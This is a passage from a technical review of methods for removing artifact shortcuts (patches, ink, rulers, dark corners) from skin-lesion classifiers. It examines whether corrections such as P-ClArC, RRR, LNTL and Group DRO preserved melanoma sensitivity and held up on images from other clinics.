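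Coloured patches take much less work to remove, because an algorithm can find them by colour. The method of Weng and colleagues could reduce the work for rulers, since its detector also learns from yes-or-no labels. Researchers can train any number of networks on cleaned images, whereas a CAV applies to only one layer of one network.

For patches, then, there is little reason to skip cleaning as a baseline. For ink and rulers, a CAV means researchers have to outline far fewer artifacts, but they still have to cut out some real ones and paste them into other images to test the corrected network.

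## Did the corrections preserve melanoma detection?

A correction preserves melanoma detection if the network catches as many melanomas as before without raising more false alarms. Checking this requires both sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, because any network can raise one by lowering the other. It also requires separate figures for images with and without the artifact. Sensitivity should rise for melanomas beside a patch, which the shortcut causes the network to miss, and should at least stay the same for melanomas without one.

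Nauta and colleagues come closest to reporting all of this. They give sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 0.4, and they tested malignant lesions before and after pasting in a patch. Maron and colleagues also report sensitivity and specificity, as do Pewton and colleagues, but for dark corners. Rieger and colleagues give only AUC and F1. The studies that tested P-ClArC and related methods on ISIC 2019 mostly give accuracy over all eight diagnoses, sometimes with F1.

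Work from 2025 and 2026 is only a little more informative. The worst-group accuracies of DIAL and SpurCon set a lower limit on sensitivity, while S²COPE's error rates cover only cancers that the classifier had already recognised. Yang and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80% after their dynamic edit, but they give no separate figure for cancers. The overall figure is also hard to interpret, because accuracy on patched images, presumably all benign, fell by 25 points. If patches were as common in the overall test set as in the archive (about 41% of images), this fall alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 10 points, and sensitivity would have had to rise from almost zero to 100% to offset it. The overall test set must therefore contain far fewer patched images than the archive.

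### How much can an overall score hide?

ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images, of which 12,875 show ordinary moles and 4,522 show melanomas. A network's accuracy on a test set with the same proportions is

accuracy = 0.51 × (share of moles recognised) + 0.18 × (melanoma sensitivity) + 0.31 × (share of other lesions recognised).

If accuracy falls by one point and the whole loss is in melanomas, sensitivity falls by almost six points. Accuracy can also stay the same while sensitivity falls, for example when a network recognises 5 points more of the moles and 14 points fewer of the melanomas.

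In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, P-ClArC lowered ResNet50's accuracy on clean ISIC 2019 images from 87% to 82%, while the conditional version, R-ClArC, kept it at 87%. Pahde and colleagues describe accuracy as still high after all the corrections. But if P-ClArC's five-point loss came entirely from melanomas, sensitivity to melanoma fell by 28 points. This is plausible because the artifact in this experiment was a black circle that the team had pasted only into melanoma images, so the direction P-ClArC removed could easily overlap with features of melanoma.

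F1 averaged over eight diagnoses has a similar weakness. Melanoma counts for one eighth of the average, so its own F1 can fall by eight points while the average falls by one.

These tests also count an eight-diagnosis network's most probable diagnosis as its answer, without a separate threshold for melanoma. A lesion with a 45% probability of being a mole and a 40% probability of being a melanoma therefore counts as a mole, though a clinic would probably want to act on a 40% chance of melanoma. Neither accuracy nor average F1 shows how many melanomas the network would catch if it flagged lesions at lower probabilities of melanoma.

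### The network that probably called everything a mole

After Bareeva and colleagues used P-ClArC to correct EfficientNet-B0 for three artifacts, the network had an accuracy of 51.5% and an F1 of 8.5% on clean ISIC 2019 images. A network that calls every lesion a mole, and so detects no melanoma, would get the same scores if 51.5% of those images showed moles. Moles make up 50.8% of the full ISIC 2019 dataset, on which such a network would have an F1 of 8.4%.

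The conclusion that this network missed nearly every melanoma is an inference, because Bareeva and colleagues don't report results by diagnosis. It assumes that their F1 score weights every diagnosis equally. This is almost certainly true, since an average weighted by the number of images would be about 35% for a network that always predicts "mole". It also assumes that the test images have roughly the same mix of diagnoses as the whole collection. A difference of 0.7 percentage points in the share of moles could easily arise by chance in a test set of a few thousand images.

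The figures imply that the network correctly diagnosed very few melanomas, if any. With no false alarms, recognising one melanoma in a hundred would have raised the average F1 by about a quarter of a point, and recognising one in ten would have raised it by 2.3 points.

The same pattern appears on the test images with pasted reflections. The corrected network had an accuracy of 51.7% and an F1 of 8.5%, which again fits a network that always predicts "mole". The uncorrected network had an accuracy of 57.9% and an F1 of 57.1%. Accuracy alone understates the harm from the correction, because it fell by only about six points while F1 fell by almost 49.

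This reasoning doesn't work for the other two networks. After the same correction, ResNet-18 was 61.0% accurate on clean images. If 51.5% of the images show moles, it must have recognised at least about a fifth of the other lesions, even if it got every mole right. Those could have been mostly melanomas or mostly basal cell carcinomas, which make up 13% of ISIC 2019.

A ruined network can also fail in the opposite direction, by labeling nearly every image melanoma. When Dreyer and colleagues projected the hidden message out of EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on clean images fell to 19.7%. That is far below the accuracy of always answering "mole" and close to the figure for always answering "melanoma", about 18%. If the network did something close to that, it caught nearly every melanoma but was useless because it also raised a false alarm on nearly every mole.

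### Training with a disturbed patch

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give separate accuracies for cancers, benign images with a patch and benign images without one. RRR controls only the network's response to small changes in the patch, so Heo and colleagues make larger changes to the pixels inside the patch during training and require the diagnosis to stay correct. They minimize

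*L* = ℓ(*x*) + α · max ℓ(*x* + ε*M*),

where ℓ is the ordinary diagnostic loss for an image *x*, and *M* is a mask that equals 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The disturbance ε can change each pixel by up to a set amount, and the maximum is over all such disturbances. The network therefore has to give the right answer even for the most misleading version of the patch.

Finding that version exactly is too hard for a large network, so the team tried three approximations:

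- **Random noise** averages the loss over several random disturbances.
- **Worst-case search** changes the patch in seven steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss.
- **Interval bounds** carry the lowest and highest possible value of each pixel through the network, layer by layer, and train on the worst score that could result. This guarantees that no disturbance of the allowed size can do more harm, but it works poorly in large networks.

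They also combined the last two with RRR, and compared all of these with RRR, CDEP and Group DRO. Group DRO, which uses no masks, gives more training weight to whichever group of images has the highest loss.

The team used Rieger and colleagues' images, 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign, and held out 15% for testing. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The last column is the mean of the first two, calculated for this report to show whether the network became better at separating cancers from benign lesions when no patch is present.

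| Training | Cancers (sensitivity) | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Mean without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 55.9 | 96.5 | 68 |
| RRR | 63.2 | 67.1 | 99.0 | 65 |
| CDEP | 62.2 | 72.1 | 98.9 | 67 |
| Group DRO | 64.1 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 68 |
| Random noise | 71.0 | 62.3 | 97.8 | 67 |
| Worst-case search | 71.7 | 65.4 | 99.0 | 69 |
| Interval bounds | 67.7 | 68.4 | 98.5 | 68 |
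| Interval bounds and RRR | 68.9 | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68 |
| Worst-case search and RRR | 70.4 | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70 |

Every correction missed more cancers than ordinary training did. CDEP and RRR lost the most sensitivity, about 17 and 16 percentage points. If the test set has the same proportions as the whole collection, CDEP prevented about 235 false alarms on benign lesions without a patch but missed about 60 more cancers. Worst-case search with RRR had a better tradeoff than CDEP, with about 200 fewer false alarms and about 31 more missed cancers. Group DRO also made many more errors on patched moles.

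These figures are uncertain because sensitivity varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations from 4 to 17 points. All eight corrections were also compared with the same three uncorrected runs, so if those runs happened to have unusually high sensitivity, every correction would look worse than it is.

The last column hardly changes from row to row, so most of the corrections did little more than raising the decision threshold would have. A successful correction should produce some shift of this kind. Because only benign images have patches, and about half of them do, the absence of a patch doubles the odds that a lesion is malignant. If a network stops using patches, the odds of malignancy it assigns to each unpatched lesion should therefore fall by about half. At the same threshold, it will then raise fewer false alarms and miss more cancers.

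If this were the whole explanation, a new threshold would restore the lost sensitivity. A threshold of 0.5 means odds of 1, and halving those odds gives a threshold of about 0.33. The actual shift could be smaller, because the network can still recognise many of the SONIC images by the child's skin or the camera. Heo and colleagues report results at only one threshold, so we can't check this. They take the smaller gap between cancers and unpatched benign lesions as a sign that the combined methods rely less on patches. But raising the uncorrected network's threshold would also have narrowed that gap.

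RRR's mean of 65 is the lowest in the table, which suggests that it also lost some real diagnostic ability. Heo and colleagues argue that RRR works only if the network's response is very smooth everywhere, and that this smoothing also weakens the response to useful features. They found signs of this in a test where each picture combined a handwritten digit with a misleading pattern. RRR almost eliminated the network's gradient on the pattern, but that gradient was still 26% as large as the gradient on the rest of the picture, compared with 5% for interval bounds. RRR must therefore have weakened the response to the digit too.

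The averages in the paper don't show the loss of sensitivity. Mean accuracy over the three groups rose from 77.3% with ordinary training to 79.6% with worst-case search and RRR, although the network trained with worst-case search and RRR missed more cancers. Two of the three groups are benign, so a network can raise its average by predicting "benign" more often.

None of the groups contains a cancer with a patch, so the study doesn't show whether any method prevents the most dangerous error, which is classifying such a cancer as benign. The team did test benign images after replacing the patches with a colour close to that of the skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with interval bounds and RRR. So these networks probably still used the patch as evidence that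 a lesion was benign, even after training designed to prevent it. The flat area of colour could have caused part of the fall, and the paper gives no figure for the uncorrected network.

### When a pasted artifact covers the lesion

Researchers have to paste patches into melanoma images to test whether a patch makes a classifier miss the melanoma. But a pasted patch can hide part of the lesion, and no correction can restore that evidence. Pahde and colleagues warn in *Reveal to Revise* that this makes scores on the original and patched images hard to compare.

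Patches that cover part of the lesion could explain much of the loss in accuracy, even without a shortcut. In the experiment by Nauta and colleagues, the pasted patch covered part of the lesion in 27% of the malignant test images. In *Reveal to Revise*, pasted patches lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 80.1% to 71.5%. If the patch covered part of the lesion in 27% of those images too, and the network recognised only half of the covered lesions instead of 80%, accuracy would fall by about 8 points without any shortcut, nearly all of the observed loss.

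This makes it hard to judge how well a correction worked. RRR raised VGG-16's accuracy on the patched images by 2.9 points, to 74.4%, but that gain could be a third of the accuracy lost to the shortcut or nearly all of it.

Bolelli and colleagues found that melanomas tend to fill more of the frame than moles, so pasted patches probably affect them more. A test with such patches can therefore exaggerate the melanoma shortcut in particular.

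Researchers can control for this by covering the same area with artificial skin and comparing the two results, as Nauta and colleagues did for their uncorrected network. Leaving out images where the artifact touches the lesion also works, but it removes many of the largest melanomas.

A poisoned test can also make a shortcut's effect look smaller than it is. If researchers paste a patch into every ISIC 2019 test image, the patch favours the correct answer in the roughly half that show moles. Suppose the patches raise the share of moles recognised from 90% to 98% and lower melanoma sensitivity from 70% to 47%. The gain and loss cancel out, so overall accuracy stays the same even though the network now misses more than half of the melanomas. Overall accuracy would also show no benefit from a correction that reversed both changes.

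### Changes on unaltered test images

Test images without pasted artifacts avoid these problems, but they can show only the harm a correction does, not whether it removed the shortcut. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with the uncorrected network, or a range of changes where a study tested several networks. The accuracies marked "about" are calculated from sensitivity, specificity and the share of cancers in the data.

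| Correction and artifact | Study | Images and networks | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC, patch | Pahde and colleagues | ISIC 2019, three networks | −0.8 to +0.2 | – | – |
| P-ClArC, three artifacts | Bareeva and colleagues | ISIC 2019, three networks | −33.8 to −15.7 | – | – |
| R-ClArC, three artifacts | Bareeva and colleagues | ISIC 2019, three networks | −0.9 to −0.3 | – | – |
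| A-ClArC, patch | Pahde and colleagues | ISIC 2019, three networks | −2.2 to −0.5 | – | – |
| RR-ClArC, hidden message | Dreyer and colleagues | ISIC 2019, three networks | −5.5 to −1.9 | – | – |
| CDEP, patch | Pahde and colleagues | ISIC 2019, two networks | −1.8 to +0.1 | – | – |
| RRR, patch | Pahde and colleagues | ISIC 2019, three networks | −2.1 to +0.1 | – | – |
| Dynamic edit, patch | Yang and colleagues | ISIC, two classes, EfficientNet-B4 | +1.0 | – | – |
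| Inpainting, patch | Nauta and colleagues | Archive, VGG16 | about +2 | −3.4 | +2.5 |
| CDEP, patch | Heo and colleagues | Archive, small network | about +6 | −17.4 | +9.3 |
| RRR, patch | Heo and colleagues | Archive, small network | about +4 | −16.4 | +6.9 |
| Worst-case search and RRR, patch | Heo and colleagues | Archive, small network | about +6 | −9.2 | +8.0 |

The R-ClArC row is for the version that requires both a detected artifact and a matching diagnosis.

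Sensitivity fell while accuracy rose in all four rows that include a sensitivity figure. Only about one in nine images in the archive is malignant, so a small gain on benign lesions can outweigh a large loss on cancers in overall accuracy. The ISIC 2019 networks may have behaved differently, since they distinguish eight diagnoses and most started from a better baseline. But their small changes in accuracy don't show that they still catch as many melanomas.

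The falls in sensitivity don't prove lasting harm either, because specificity rose each time. It would be fairer to choose a new threshold for each corrected network on validation images, so that its specificity matched the uncorrected network's, and then compare sensitivity on the test images. Neither Nauta and colleagues nor Heo and colleagues report this comparison. Of the methods Heo and colleagues tested, worst-case search with RRR seems the most likely to show higher sensitivity than ordinary training in such a comparison, since its mean without patches was two points higher, but with only three runs that difference could be due to chance.

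## Did the corrections hold on images from other clinics?

Held-out test images usually come from the same clinics as the training images, with the same cameras, patients and habits of placing stickers or rulers. The main papers on CDEP, R-ClArC and RR-ClArC tested their skin-lesion networks only on held-out ISIC images, as did Pahde and colleagues in *Reveal to Revise*. Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on skin images from clinics outside the training data.

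The fullest evidence on other clinics comes from different corrections, which researchers tested on these images:

| Test set | Size | Type of image |
|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 130 lesions | dermoscopic, with and without ink |
| Atlas, also released as Derm7pt | 1,011 lesions | one dermoscopic and one clinical image of each |
| PH2 | 200 images | dermoscopic |
| PAD-UFES-20 (Brazil) | 531 images used | clinical, taken with smartphones |
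| Asan (Seoul) | 852 images | clinical |
| MClass | 200 images | 100 dermoscopic (from ISIC), 100 clinical |

Clinical images here are ordinary close-ups taken without a dermoscope. They are the hardest test for a network trained on ISIC because they look so different from its training images.

### The closest tests of explanation-based corrections

*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) presents a method that combines concept directions with RRR. The method converts each activation into scores for concepts such as "ruler", makes the diagnosis from those scores, and penalizes the gradient for any concept that a person has ruled out. The artifact tests used only ISIC images. In the one test on another collection, the Diverse Dermatology Images, the team ruled out "dark skin" instead of an artifact. AUC rose from 0.634 to 0.646 overall and from 0.579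 to 0.600 on the darkest skin. Penalizing a concept can help a little on new images, but it is unknown whether this also works for rulers or patches.

Attia and Mukherjee tested CAMEO, which repaints the skin around each lesion, on images from outside its training collection. They trained on HAM10000, where most patients have light skin, and tested on 100 ISIC images of dark skin, half of them melanomas. The table compares networks before and after the correction. The AUC values are based on only the 63 test images that most resembled the training data.

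| Training images | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,548, half of them melanomas | 64% → 66% | 0.796 → 0.676 |
| 6,998, mostly benign | 82% → 63% | 0.861 → 0.726 |

The corrected network got two more images right in the first row, which is the paper's main comparison, but 19 fewer in the second. AUC fell in both rows, although 63 images are too few to estimate it precisely. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that their correction doesn't reduce accuracy, which is roughly true on HAM10000 but doesn't fit these results.

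### Training a network to hide the artifact

Adversarial unlearning needs a label for whether each training image contains the artifact, but no mask or CAV. The network has an extractor that turns the image into an activation, a head that uses the activation to make the diagnosis, and a second head that uses it to detect the artifact. The artifact head learns to detect rulers, for example, while the extractor learns to produce activations from which that head can't detect them.

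A method called Learning Not to Learn (LNTL) does this by reversing a gradient. The artifact head changes its weights to lower its own loss, *L*(artifact), as usual. The extractor's weights θ change by

−η (∂*L*(diagnosis)/∂θ − μ ∂*L*(artifact)/∂θ),

where η is the step size and μ sets the strength of the unlearning. The minus sign before μ means that the extractor moves in the direction that makes the artifact head worse. LNTL also adds a term that rewards uncertainty in the artifact head's answers.

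Gradient reversal has a weakness, because it rewards the extractor for making the artifact head wrong. If the head answers "no ruler" for every image with a ruler and "ruler" for all the others, the activation still contains everything needed to tell them apart. Turning a Blind Eye (TABE) aims for a head that can only guess. If *q* is the head's probability that a ruler is present, the extractor minimizes

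−½ log *q* − ½ log(1 − *q*).

This loss is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 2.31 at both 0.01 and 0.99, so the extractor can't reduce it by making the head confidently wrong. A third version, CLGR, combines the loss with gradient reversal.

All three versions, like LEACE, can remove medical evidence that is correlated with the artifact. But they also retrain the extractor, which LEACE does not, so the network can learn to use other evidence in place of what was removed.

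### Seven artifacts at once

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto and colleagues used LNTL with seven artifact heads: dark corners, hair, rulers, ink, patches, and the borders and bubbles of the gel under the lens. They split images from the 2018 ISIC challenge into a "trap set", where artifacts that appear with melanoma in the training part appear with benign lesions in the test part, so a network that relies on them does badly on the test.

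The table gives AUC in per cent. "Background replaced" means that the team painted the average training image over everything outside the lesion.

| Network | Correction | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| ResNet18 | LNTL | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| ResNet18 | Background replaced | 62.4 | 70.5 | – |
| Inceptionv4 | None | 52.6 | 78.5 | 63.4 |
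| Inceptionv4 | Background replaced | 55.8 | 72.4 | – |
| ResNet152 | LNTL | 54.5 | 78.4 | 70.1 |

Even after unlearning, both networks were close to chance on the trap test. The team concluded that current methods were not ready, and that LNTL had helped only on the clinical Atlas images. The conclusion about LNTL seems to rest on comparing the corrected ResNet152 with the uncorrected Inceptionv4, a different network. ResNet18 is the only network the team tested both with and without LNTL, and it also gained 3.8 points on the dermoscopic Atlas images. That gain is modest and comes from one small network, but it is better than the paper's conclusion suggests.

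Replacing the background gave ResNet18 by far its best score on the trap test and its worst on the Atlas. A correction can therefore do well on ISIC images with the artifacts reversed and still hurt performance on another collection.

The Atlas's rulers and ink marks also look different from ISIC's, and it has no patches. The team trained a separate detector for each artifact on ISIC images. The ruler detector's AUC fell from 0.982 on ISIC to 0.703 on the Atlas, and the ink detector's fell from 0.978 to 0.757. A diagnostic network that has learned to use ISIC's rulers may therefore respond only weakly to those in the Atlas, which would leave a correction little to improve.

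### Ink and rulers on the Heidelberg images

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, suspected that the seven heads had interfered with each other, so they removed one artifact at a time. They tested on the 130 Heidelberg lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed with and without ink. For rulers, they superimposed scales on the ink-free images because the original ruler images were unavailable. The models had not been trained on the Heidelberg images, so this tested the corrections on images from another clinic.

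But the shortcut was partly artificial. Winkler's commercial network was not available either, so the team trained an EfficientNet-B3 on ISIC 2017 and ISIC 2020 and exaggerated the bias until the network made similar errors. They deleted all benign training images with ink and added about 20 altered copies of each malignant image with ink. They did much the same for rulers, with 18 copies. The table gives AUC averaged over six runs.

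| Correction | Without ink | With ink | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| LNTL | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| TABE | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| CLGR | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method recovered about 60% of the AUC lost to ink and about three quarters of the AUC lost to rulers. AUC on the clean images hardly changed, but these lesions were so easy to classify that it had little room to change. At a threshold of 0.5, CLGR also raised accuracy on images with rulers from 68.2% to 89.9%, compared with 96.3% on the clean images.

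These results are among the clearest successes of any correction on images from another clinic. They show that unlearning works when the shortcut is strong, known to the researchers, and present in the new images. They leave open how much unlearning would help a network trained on the unaltered ISIC dataset, where many benign images also have rulers and the shortcut is weaker.

### Does unlearning rulers help on other collections?

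Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei next trained versions of a different network, ResNeXt-101, on the original ISIC images, without exaggerating the bias, and tested them on the Atlas, Asan and MClass. Their summary of the results appears to contain an error that makes the corrections look much better than they were. The row labelled as the baseline repeats the figures for the uncorrected EfficientNet-B3, while the corrected networks are all ResNeXt-101. The right baseline appears elsewhere in the paper. The table gives AUC for both baselines and for the network that unlearned rulers with CLGR.

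| Network | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | Asan, clinical | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, uncorrected | 0.757 | 0.565 | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.775 |
| ResNeXt-101, uncorrected | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.744 |
| ResNeXt-101, rulers unlearned | 0.818 | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.886 | 0.882 |

Unlearning rulers lowers AUC on Asan by 0.008 compared with the right baseline, and the differences on the two Atlas sets are just as small. Using the wrong baseline makes the change on Asan look like a gain of 0.283.

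The gains are on MClass. Its dermoscopic images come from the ISIC archive, so they are not an external test, although the team removed them from the training data. The gain of 0.138 on the clinical images is large but uncertain, because that set has only 20 malignant lesions, which gives an AUC of 0.744 a standard error of about 0.07. Results also vary between training runs. The paper gives two sets of results for what seems to be the same LNTL network, and they differ by up to 0.028.

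The other ink and ruler corrections did no better. The team tried LNTL, TABE and CLGR on each artifact, giving six corrected networks. On the dermoscopic Atlas images, the only external set of the same type as the training images, all six scored below the uncorrected network, by 0.001 to 0.082. Across the Atlas and Asan sets, only 2 of the 18 results were higher than the uncorrected network's, both for TABE on clinical Atlas images. These results suggest that unlearning ink or rulers does not by itself make a network better at diagnosing lesions from other clinics.

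### Which artifacts does a trap set reverse?

Two years after their first attempt, Bissoto and colleagues reported much better results on trap sets in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*. They used ISIC 2019 without its carcinomas and split the images into training and test sets at bias levels between 0 and 1. The bias level is the probability that an algorithm, rather than chance, assigns an image to one of the sets. The algorithm chooses assignments that make the artifacts misleading.

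The table shows the correlation of each artifact with melanoma at level 1.

| Artifact | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | +0.352 | −0.335 |
| Dark corners | +0.360 | −0.438 |
| Hair | −0.282 | +0.296 |
| Gel border | +0.178 | −0.350 |
| Ink | +0.096 | −0.113 |
| Gel bubbles | +0.056 | +0.049 |
| Coloured patch | −0.062 | −0.319 |

Rulers, dark corners and hair each have a correlation with diagnosis that reverses between the training and test parts, so a network that relies on them will rank many lesions wrongly. But patches go with benign lesions in both parts, and more strongly in the test part, so a network scores better if it treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The algorithm that split the data probably couldn't reverse this correlation, because the data contain no melanomas with a patch. A better score on this test is therefore evidence about whether a network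 uses rulers and dark corners, but it can't show that the network has stopped using patches.

### Group DRO and NoiseCrop

The team combined a correction during training with another at test time. For training they used Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of whichever group of images has the highest loss:

min over θ of max over *e* of *L*ₑ(θ),

where *L*ₑ is the average loss in group *e*. Suppose that 90% of benign images have no ruler and a loss of 0.1, while the 10% with a ruler have a loss of 1.2. The average is 0.21. A network with losses of 0.3 and 0.5 has a higher average, 0.32, so ordinary training would reject it. Group DRO would prefer it, because the worst loss falls from 1.2 to 0.5.

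Each group was one combination of artifacts and diagnosis. Seven artifacts and two diagnoses allow 256 groups, and more than 90 of them occurred in training. Group DRO can't help with a group that has no training images, and melanomas with patches are probably such a group.

NoiseCrop, the test-time correction, changes only the test images. It keeps the lesion and a little skin around it, replaces everything else with random coloured pixels, and enlarges the result until the lesion fills as much of the picture as possible. This removes most artifacts, but it also removes information about how large the lesion appeared in the original image.

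| Correction | AUC on the trap test, bias level 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 |
| NoiseCrop | just over 0.72 |
| Group DRO and NoiseCrop | 0.74 |

NoiseCrop accounts for most of the gain, and it works even on an otherwise uncorrected network. So even a network trained on heavily biased images had learned a good deal about lesions, but the artifacts in the test images were overriding what it had learned.

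### Mixed results on PH2, Derm7pt and PAD-UFES-20

The team then tested the same networks on four external sets. Here the results depended on both the correction and the collection:

- **PH2.** Group DRO alone beat ordinary training at every bias level, but adding NoiseCrop made the results worse.
- **Derm7pt, clinical.** Group DRO alone helped only when the training data were highly biased.
- **Derm7pt, dermoscopic.** Neither correction helped.
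- **PAD-UFES-20.** The combination of Group DRO and NoiseCrop was consistently better than ordinary training.

The combination that did best on the trap test helped on only one of the four sets. Bissoto and colleagues summarize their findings as an improvement on three of the four, but that is true only if one picks the better correction for each set after seeing the results, and a clinic would have to choose one beforehand.

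They attribute this to the networks learning to ignore particular artifacts without learning to rely more on medical features. PH2 contains dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 contains ink, both of which also occur in ISIC 2019. Derm7pt has few dark corners, and its rulers have a different style. The difference in rulers is consistent with the ruler detector's poor performance on the Atlas, whose images Derm7pt contains.

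The explanation is plausible for PH2 but less convincing for PAD-UFES-20. Ink had a correlation of at most 0.096 with melanoma in the training images, so there was little ink shortcut to unlearn. NoiseCrop also enlarges the lesion, which may simply have made the smartphone photographs look more like the dermoscopic training images.

None of the four sets contains a patch, so they can show whether removing the patch shortcut improves or harms diagnosis elsewhere, but not whether the shortcut is gone. Researchers could test both by pasting patches beside the melanomas in Derm7pt and running a network on the images with and without the patches, before and after the correction. The experiment would be fairly easy, but nobody seems to have done it.

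The team has also changed its view of why NoiseCrop failed. In 2022, they thought the random pixels were an unlikely cause, since the method had worked so well on ISIC. They suspected that covering the background had removed other shortcuts, and that the scores without NoiseCrop were too optimistic. A year later, in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) wrote that NoiseCrop discards useful information in healthy skin and adds unfamiliar patterns.

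Their replacement leaves the image unchanged. Someone marks a few points on the lesion and a few on artifacts or background, and the method switches off the 90% of the last layer's channels that respond least to the lesion points relative to the other points. With 20 points of each kind, AUC on the hardest trap set was 0.750, compared with 0.727 for NoiseCrop and 0.584 without correction. With one point on the lesion and one on an artifact, it was still 0.722. The method does not need full lesion outlines, but the team tested it only on ISIC images.

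### A second test on the same four collections

In *EPVT*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) retested several corrections on these four sets with a vision transformer. They divided ISIC 2019 into groups of images with dark corners, hair, gel bubbles or rulers, and a group of clean images. Their own method, EPVT, learns a small set of extra inputs for each group and combines them according to which groups a new image resembles. The table gives AUC in per cent over five runs, with standard deviations of one to two points. The paper's main table seems to switch the headings for PAD-UFES-20 and PH2, so the columns here follow the paper's text.

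| Training | Derm7pt, dermoscopic | Derm7pt, clinical | PAD-UFES-20 | PH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 71.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.5 | 72.9 | 81.5 | 84.6 |
| Gradient reversal (DANN) | 81.8 | 73.1 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| EPVT | 83.7 | 74.0 | 86.7 | 91.9 |

Group DRO and gradient reversal changed AUC by at most about two points, roughly as much as it varied between runs. EPVT did better, with its largest gains on PH2 and PAD-UFES-20, the two datasets where the earlier corrections had helped.

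It is unclear how much of EPVT's gain comes from dealing with artifacts. When Yan and colleagues added its parts one by one, the largest jump on both sets came from mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their diagnoses. Mixup is a general way to make networks less sensitive to the details of their training images. EPVT used it to blend images from different artifact groups, but the team didn't test whether blending random images would work as well.

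### What is left after the artifact is gone

In the talk *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) concluded that making the networks robust to artifacts had not made them more robust in general. His diagram of the problem shows why: a hospital's way of taking pictures determines which artifacts appear, and its participation in the dataset affects which diagnoses appear. Anything that identifies the hospital can therefore predict the diagnosis, even if it is not a visible object.

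Based on Nauta and colleagues' counts, the rule "no patch means malignant" has an AUC of 0.73. If a network can recognise the images that had patches by the children's skin or the camera's colours, it can keep that AUC after every patch is removed. In a clinic that photographs only adults with a different camera, the AUC of those cues would fall to 0.5. The network would then do worse there than its ISIC score suggests, even though the correction had worked.

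**Camera.** Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to remove the camera's influence by making their networks unlearn the size of the original image, which differs between cameras. Across five architectures, unlearning it with TABE raised AUC by an average of 0.072 on Asan and 0.037 on the clinical Atlas images, though AUC fell on both sets with ResNet-101. On the dermoscopic Atlas images, the average gain was only 0.004. With ResNeXt-101, unlearning image size also worked better on average than unlearning ink or rulers. But ISIC told the team that image size is linked to the clinic an image came from, so the networks may also have unlearned differences between patients.

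*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared shortcuts that a mask can cover with shortcuts it can't. The test images were small pictures of clothing with a coloured square in the corner, a background scene, or a camera-like tint over the whole image. Training on the object alone helped most with the square and the strongly misleading backgrounds, but less reliably with the tint. Penalties on heatmaps raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, though they increased the share of the heatmap that fell on the object by up to 14 points.

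Another approach is to adjust the network to the new clinic. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (2023) notes that even a new imaging system or an unfamiliar part of the body can make a network less accurate. The study tested eight methods that use unlabelled images from the new source, and all eight made networks better at distinguishing melanomas from moles on most collections. These methods can be used without knowing which artifact or camera setting is responsible, but they need images from each new clinic.

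*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) found that differences in accuracy between age groups remained with balanced training data, whereas differences between the sexes came mainly from imbalance. Age is harder to treat as a shortcut because it is real evidence about the diagnosis. But a network that learned from the SONIC images that lesions on young skin are always benign could miss a rare melanoma in a child.

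Attia and Mukherjee's uncorrected network, when trained on the balanced images, was 84.8% accurate on HAM10000 but only 64.0% accurate on images of dark skin. More than a third of the dark-skin images produced activations outside the normal range for HAM10000. These images also came from different sources than HAM10000, so skin colour may not explain the whole drop.

**Case mix.** The diagnoses in the training data can affect whether an artifact makes a network miss melanomas or raise false alarms. Bissoto quotes figures from the 2019 ISIC challenge in which average sensitivity was about 0.70 for all melanomas but 0.53 for those with pen marks. He attributes this to pen marks being more common beside actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma in the training images. In Winkler's experiment, where the choice was between melanoma and moles, ink caused false alarms instead. Collections also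 differ in their labels. *BenchMD* (2023), which compares images from Spain, Austria, Australia and Brazil, had to merge their diagnoses into five broad groups, and even these contain different levels of detail.

Bissoto and colleagues kept only melanomas, moles and benign keratoses in their external tests. They left out basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which a clinic would also have to recognise.
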